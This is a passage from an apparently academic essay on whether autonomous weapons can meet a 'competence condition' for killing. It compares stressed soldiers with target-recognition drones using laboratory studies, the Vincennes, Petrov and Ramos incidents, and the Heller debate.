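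People under fire can misjudge what is happening to their own bodies. Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing*, studied military trainees who fired painful but non-lethal rounds at each other in pairs. The trainees took an average of 69 hits each, but immediately afterwards they estimated only about 26 on average. They also thought the 28-minute exercise had lasted about 15 minutes. Trainees whose cortisol rose more tended to underestimate by more. Someone who misses more than half the hits on his own body may well also miss details of the vehicle he is aiming at.

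Errors can also begin before the person has looked properly. In *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, Li and Cui (2026) reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies and concluded that stress may make officers expect a threat and look less steadily at what is in front of them. In some cases an officer shoots because he expects a threat, before he has seen whether there is one.

### What these experiments left out

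The competence objection is mainly about cases an agent has not learned to handle, like the armoured harvester. The table shows how far each experiment tested such cases and whether people could decline to answer.

| Study | Decision | Way to decline | Anything unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes and colleagues (2015 and 2020) | Which display had the stronger patch | None | No |
| Smith and colleagues | Whether a picture was old or new | None | Yes, but "new" was a listed answer |
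| Cantelon and colleagues | Enemy or friend | None | Only blends of patterns the soldiers had learned |
| Baldwin and colleagues | Whether and when to shoot | Hold fire | A familiar object in a confusing moment |

In the soldiers' task, letting a figure pass amounted to answering "friend", and soldiers who did so received a shock or vibration if the figure was an enemy. They had no way to say "I can't tell" and wait for a better view.

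The police officers could hold fire, and the bystander's phone is the closest parallel in these studies to the harvester. But every officer knew what a phone was, so those who fired at it failed to recognize it under pressure. Nobody asked the officers how confident they were at each point, so we don't know whether those who fired at the phone overrode doubts or had none.

The experiments show that people make serious errors under pressure, and suggest that stress can weaken their sense of which answers are wrong. They do not establish whether a frightened soldier would still notice that a supposed tank has a rotating reel. The students' AUROC scores also cannot usefully be compared with those of a classifier tested on a different task. A fair test would show the same scenes to stressed soldiers and automated target recognisers, include unlisted objects, and let both decline to answer.

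### Vincennes, Afghanistan and the Soviet missile warning

Real incidents include unfamiliar situations but provide no error rates. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them, but the ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The Navy's investigation concluded that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data to fit the attack they expected may have played a major part. The Stanley Center, an American policy organisation, cites the case as a deadly mistake with humans "notionally in the loop".

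Ramos gave his mistaken order in Afghanistan 20 hours into a 27-hour firefight, after his platoon had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet and taken several casualties. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, and they hit the wrong location. One Ranger was shot, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

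In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre when a satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had been far from certain. He expected a real first strike to involve far more missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

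| Decision | Evidence for an attack | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Five launches reported by satellite | Too few missiles, and nothing on ground radar |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew reports of a descending fighter | Recorded climb and civilian code |
| Ramos, 2009 | Intercepts, snipers and machine gunners | None that he knew of |

The crew of the Vincennes failed to use information that could have corrected them. This human failure matters most to the competence condition, because the crew could have recognised that their understanding of the situation was inconsistent. Ramos's case is harder to judge. His sources agreed, but reports of movement may be equally consistent with friendly troops, much as the footage of the Razzo family's houses was consistent with an ordinary household. Whether he should have checked further depends on how much time he had and what he could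 have asked. He thinks a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

Petrov is the best example of the thick reading. He recognised that the warning might be unreliable and could say why, partly because he knew something about how a nuclear war would probably start. A program that only classified satellite signals could not have used that knowledge. But people remember Petrov because he was right. An officer who dismissed a real attack for the same reasons would now be an example of fatal overconfidence. Petrov was also under a different kind of pressure from the other two, because he was not under fire.

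### The parity argument

Defenders of autonomous weapons can use such failures to argue as follows.

1. The competence condition permits someone to kill only if they have adequate second-order competence at the time.
2. Soldiers under fire often have poor second-order competence.
3. If theirs is not adequate, the condition forbids much of the killing that people ordinarily accept in a just war.
4. If theirs is adequate, a machine that does equally well must also meet the condition.
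5. So the condition either forbids most human killing in battle or permits machines.

This is a good argument against the assumption that human judgement always meets the standard. But the second half of step 5 permits only machines that do as well as the soldiers. The argument therefore provides no support for using the farmland drone, which cannot decline an object that looks enough like a tank, until somebody has tested how its performance compares with people's on that farmland.

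Critics can also resist step 3 by distinguishing a permission from an excuse. A terrified soldier who shoots a bystander holding a phone has done something impermissible, but we may not blame him much, since almost anyone might have done the same. His excuse depends on fear and lack of time. The designers of a drone have months to think and nobody is shooting at them, so they don't have that excuse for releasing a weapon with the same weakness.

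The defender can reply that generals also plan in safety, and they send soldiers into battle knowing that fear will impair them. Generals therefore need a justification for using exhausted platoons if designers need one for using a flawed drone. I think this reply succeeds, but it changes what the argument can establish, because both choices now have to meet the same standard and in some places neither may meet it. Similarly, if an operation can wait, it isn't permissible for an untrained person to take over just because the surgeon is too tired to operate safely.

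Sometimes it can't wait, as when tanks are approaching a town. The comparison between the soldier and the drone then matters most.

### Heller and his critics

The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller has compared soldiers with autonomous weapons in the most detail. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics contrast machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Real soldiers have biases and physical limits that combat makes worse. He expects machines to comply with humanitarian law better than people do as sensors and AI improve.

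Heller also argues that the law requires less understanding than critics suppose. To identify a surrender, for instance, a soldier only has to recognise conduct such as raising the hands or waving a white flag, not infer what the person is thinking. A machine could learn to recognise such conduct too.

In a case from Human Rights Watch, two children play with toy guns near a soldier and their frightened mother runs after them. Heller concedes that if the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that identifies them as toys, a person would be better than an autonomous weapon at seeing that the children are playing. The situation is unfamiliar in the critics' sense, because an accurate list of the objects, two small people and two apparent rifles, would suggest the wrong answer. Heller thinks such cases matter much less often than critics suggest.

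Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply to Heller that critics' arguments do not depend on an idealised soldier. The law of war developed around fallible people, who can still understand what it means to kill someone. They think Heller idealises the machine instead. He cites a threat-detection product that recognises some weapons with nearly 95% certainty, but they trace the figure to a promotional video for a system meant to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. They argue that performance in such a setting is a poor guide to performance in war, where the data are often poor and enemies hide.

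In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the state can show that the weapon can comply with the law at least as well as soldiers could. He expects machines to meet this standard sooner in the air and at sea than in dense cities, where they may never meet it. He would support a ban if machines never did better than people.

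Another critic, Marta Bo, objects that accuracy on test data may not predict how a system will behave in new circumstances. Heller responds that this is equally true of soldiers, because no army can train them for everything. Machines can also practise in more situations, since they need no sleep, and their training does not have to reproduce the fear of death that distorts human decisions.

Heller is right that soldiers and machines both meet situations for which nobody prepared them. But that doesn't show that they cope equally well, and the competence condition concerns how well each copes. His point about fear applies only to errors that fear causes. It helps explain why a machine might have avoided the mistake aboard the Vincennes, but fear played no part when the farmland drone struck the harvester.

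Bo also points out that without statistics on human targeting errors, the comparison has no clear benchmark. Heller calls this a legitimate concern, but thinks we can still learn a good deal from laboratory research and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy. We can learn less about second-order competence from these sources than he needs, because shooting accuracy measures whether a soldier hits what he aims at, and the laboratory tasks described above did not include objects like the harvester.

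On Heller's reading of the law, an army may attack a tank even with wounded people on its deck, provided the attack is proportionate. He accepts that machines will struggle to assess proportionality in some environments. The drone does not attempt to assess it at all, so even on his account, labelling the tank correctly does not settle whether the drone may fire.

### A capacity that fails and a capacity that is missing

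Critics often reply to the parity argument that a soldier who fails to notice his limits still has the capacity to notice them, while a closed-world classifier lacks that capacity. Similarly, a sighted driver who misses a red light differs from a blind driver, even if both cause the same crash.

The distinction is sound, and the experiments partly support it. High stress responders still did better than chance at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and in the hormone trial the deficit disappeared within the session. Because this capacity can recover, a commander can rest a platoon, rotate a crew or wait until the shooting stops, whereas rest does not improve a recogniser with three classes.

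A soldier's capacity for good judgement does not protect anyone while he cannot use it. An exhausted soldier may shoot the farmer in the harvester even though he would have known better after a night's sleep. Sosa's account of competence allows for this, since it requires being in good shape and in a suitable situation as well as having the skill. By that standard, a soldier whose judgement fails under fire lacks full competence at that moment, even if he would judge well on a quiet day.

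Suppose, for example, that a soldier holds fire at 18 of 20 unfamiliar objects when calm but at only 8 of 20 under fire, while a drone with a good novelty flag holds fire at 12 of 20 in all conditions. If a fifth of the encounters take place under fire, the soldier will hold fire at an average of 16 of every 20 objects and is the better choice. Her average drops to 10 if four fifths of them do, which makes the drone better. The two are equal when 60% of encounters take place under fire.

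The figures are made up, but they illustrate why neither side can settle the dispute with a general claim about people and machines. The soldier may be safer on a watchtower and the drone safer in an ambush. The plain recogniser from the start would do worse than the drone in this example because it has no novelty flag. The comparison also assumes that the objects look unfamiliar. If the difficulty is in interpreting the scene, as with the villagers on the tank, the flag may catch hardly anything, and even an impaired soldier could do better than the drone.

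### Training and blame

Critics also point out that armies can train people to do better and hold them responsible when they do not. The evidence on training is mixed. In Baldwin and colleagues' study, average overall performance scores rose from 50% among officers with the least training to 74% among elite tactical officers. Yet each step up the eight-level training scale raised the odds of shooting the man threatening only himself by 37%, and each extra year of service raised them by 12%. These estimates rest on only 14 such shootings, and the one for training is compatible with almost no effect. They still suggest that training can improve an officer's general performance without improving his restraint.

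Biggs and colleagues report a better result. Their trainees cleared a building containing an armed attacker and two unarmed people before and after a course that included exchanging fire with painful rounds, and they were less likely to shoot an unarmed person the second time. Li and Cui find that training helps officers look in the right places and respond faster, but has limited effects on the accuracy of experienced officers' decisions.

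Machines can also improve with training, so the ability to learn does not by itself distinguish people from machines. A more important difference may be how much information each needs to adapt. An officer can warn a platoon in the morning that farmers have started welding steel plates to their harvesters, and the soldiers can use that information the same afternoon, even if they have never seen such a machine. A recogniser with three classes cannot use the warning, so its engineers would have to collect images and retrain it. A vision-language model could take the warning as an instruction if its designers had tested the wording.

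The fact that people can be blamed is a weaker reason to prefer them to machines. Ramos told his commander at once that the order had been his decision and his responsibility. That was admirable and made it easier to learn from what happened, but he was accepting responsibility for a mistake he had already made. The prospect of blame can make people check more carefully when they have time, but it is less likely to help an officer who says he acted on automatic pilot. When a machine makes the error, a commander or designer may still be to blame for relying on it, as Schieman argues.

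### The same mistake in every copy

A last reply is that a soldier who cannot recognise an armoured harvester might be beside one who can, but if one drone cannot, every drone running the same program will probably make the same mistake in the same conditions.

In the police scenario, about one officer in five shot the bystander. If two officers had to agree before either could fire, and their errors were independent, both would make the mistake 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). But if a recogniser mislabels a fifth of such objects, checking the same image with an identical copy leaves the error rate at 20%, because the copy produces the same label.

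A shared blind spot also changes how the harm is spread. If a region has 200 armoured harvesters and soldiers independently mistake a fifth of them for tanks, they will attack about 40. If a whole fleet of drones instead has a one-in-five chance of sharing the error, the expected number is still 40, but the likely outcomes are none or all 200. An enemy who discovers a disguise that fools one drone can also use it against the rest.

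People's errors are often far from independent, however. When the Vincennes was about to fire, David Carlson, who commanded the nearby frigate USS Sides, did not think the aircraft was a threat. By his own account, he assumed that the cruiser's crew must know something he did not. He deferred to their judgment, so his own changed nothing. Ramos's snipers and machine gunners likewise agreed with each other and were wrong. Soldiers who share the same training, briefing and radio channel can also overlook the same things.

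Copies also have an advantage after the first mistake. If investigators find out why a drone struck a harvester, engineers may be able to correct the whole fleet with one update, while an army has to teach the same lesson to each new intake of soldiers. That helps only if someone learns of the mistake and the remaining drones can still be updated. Before the first mistake, an army could reduce the danger by requiring agreement between recognisers that different teams trained on different images, or between a recogniser and a person who has not seen its answer. It would first have to test whether the two tend to fail on the same objects.
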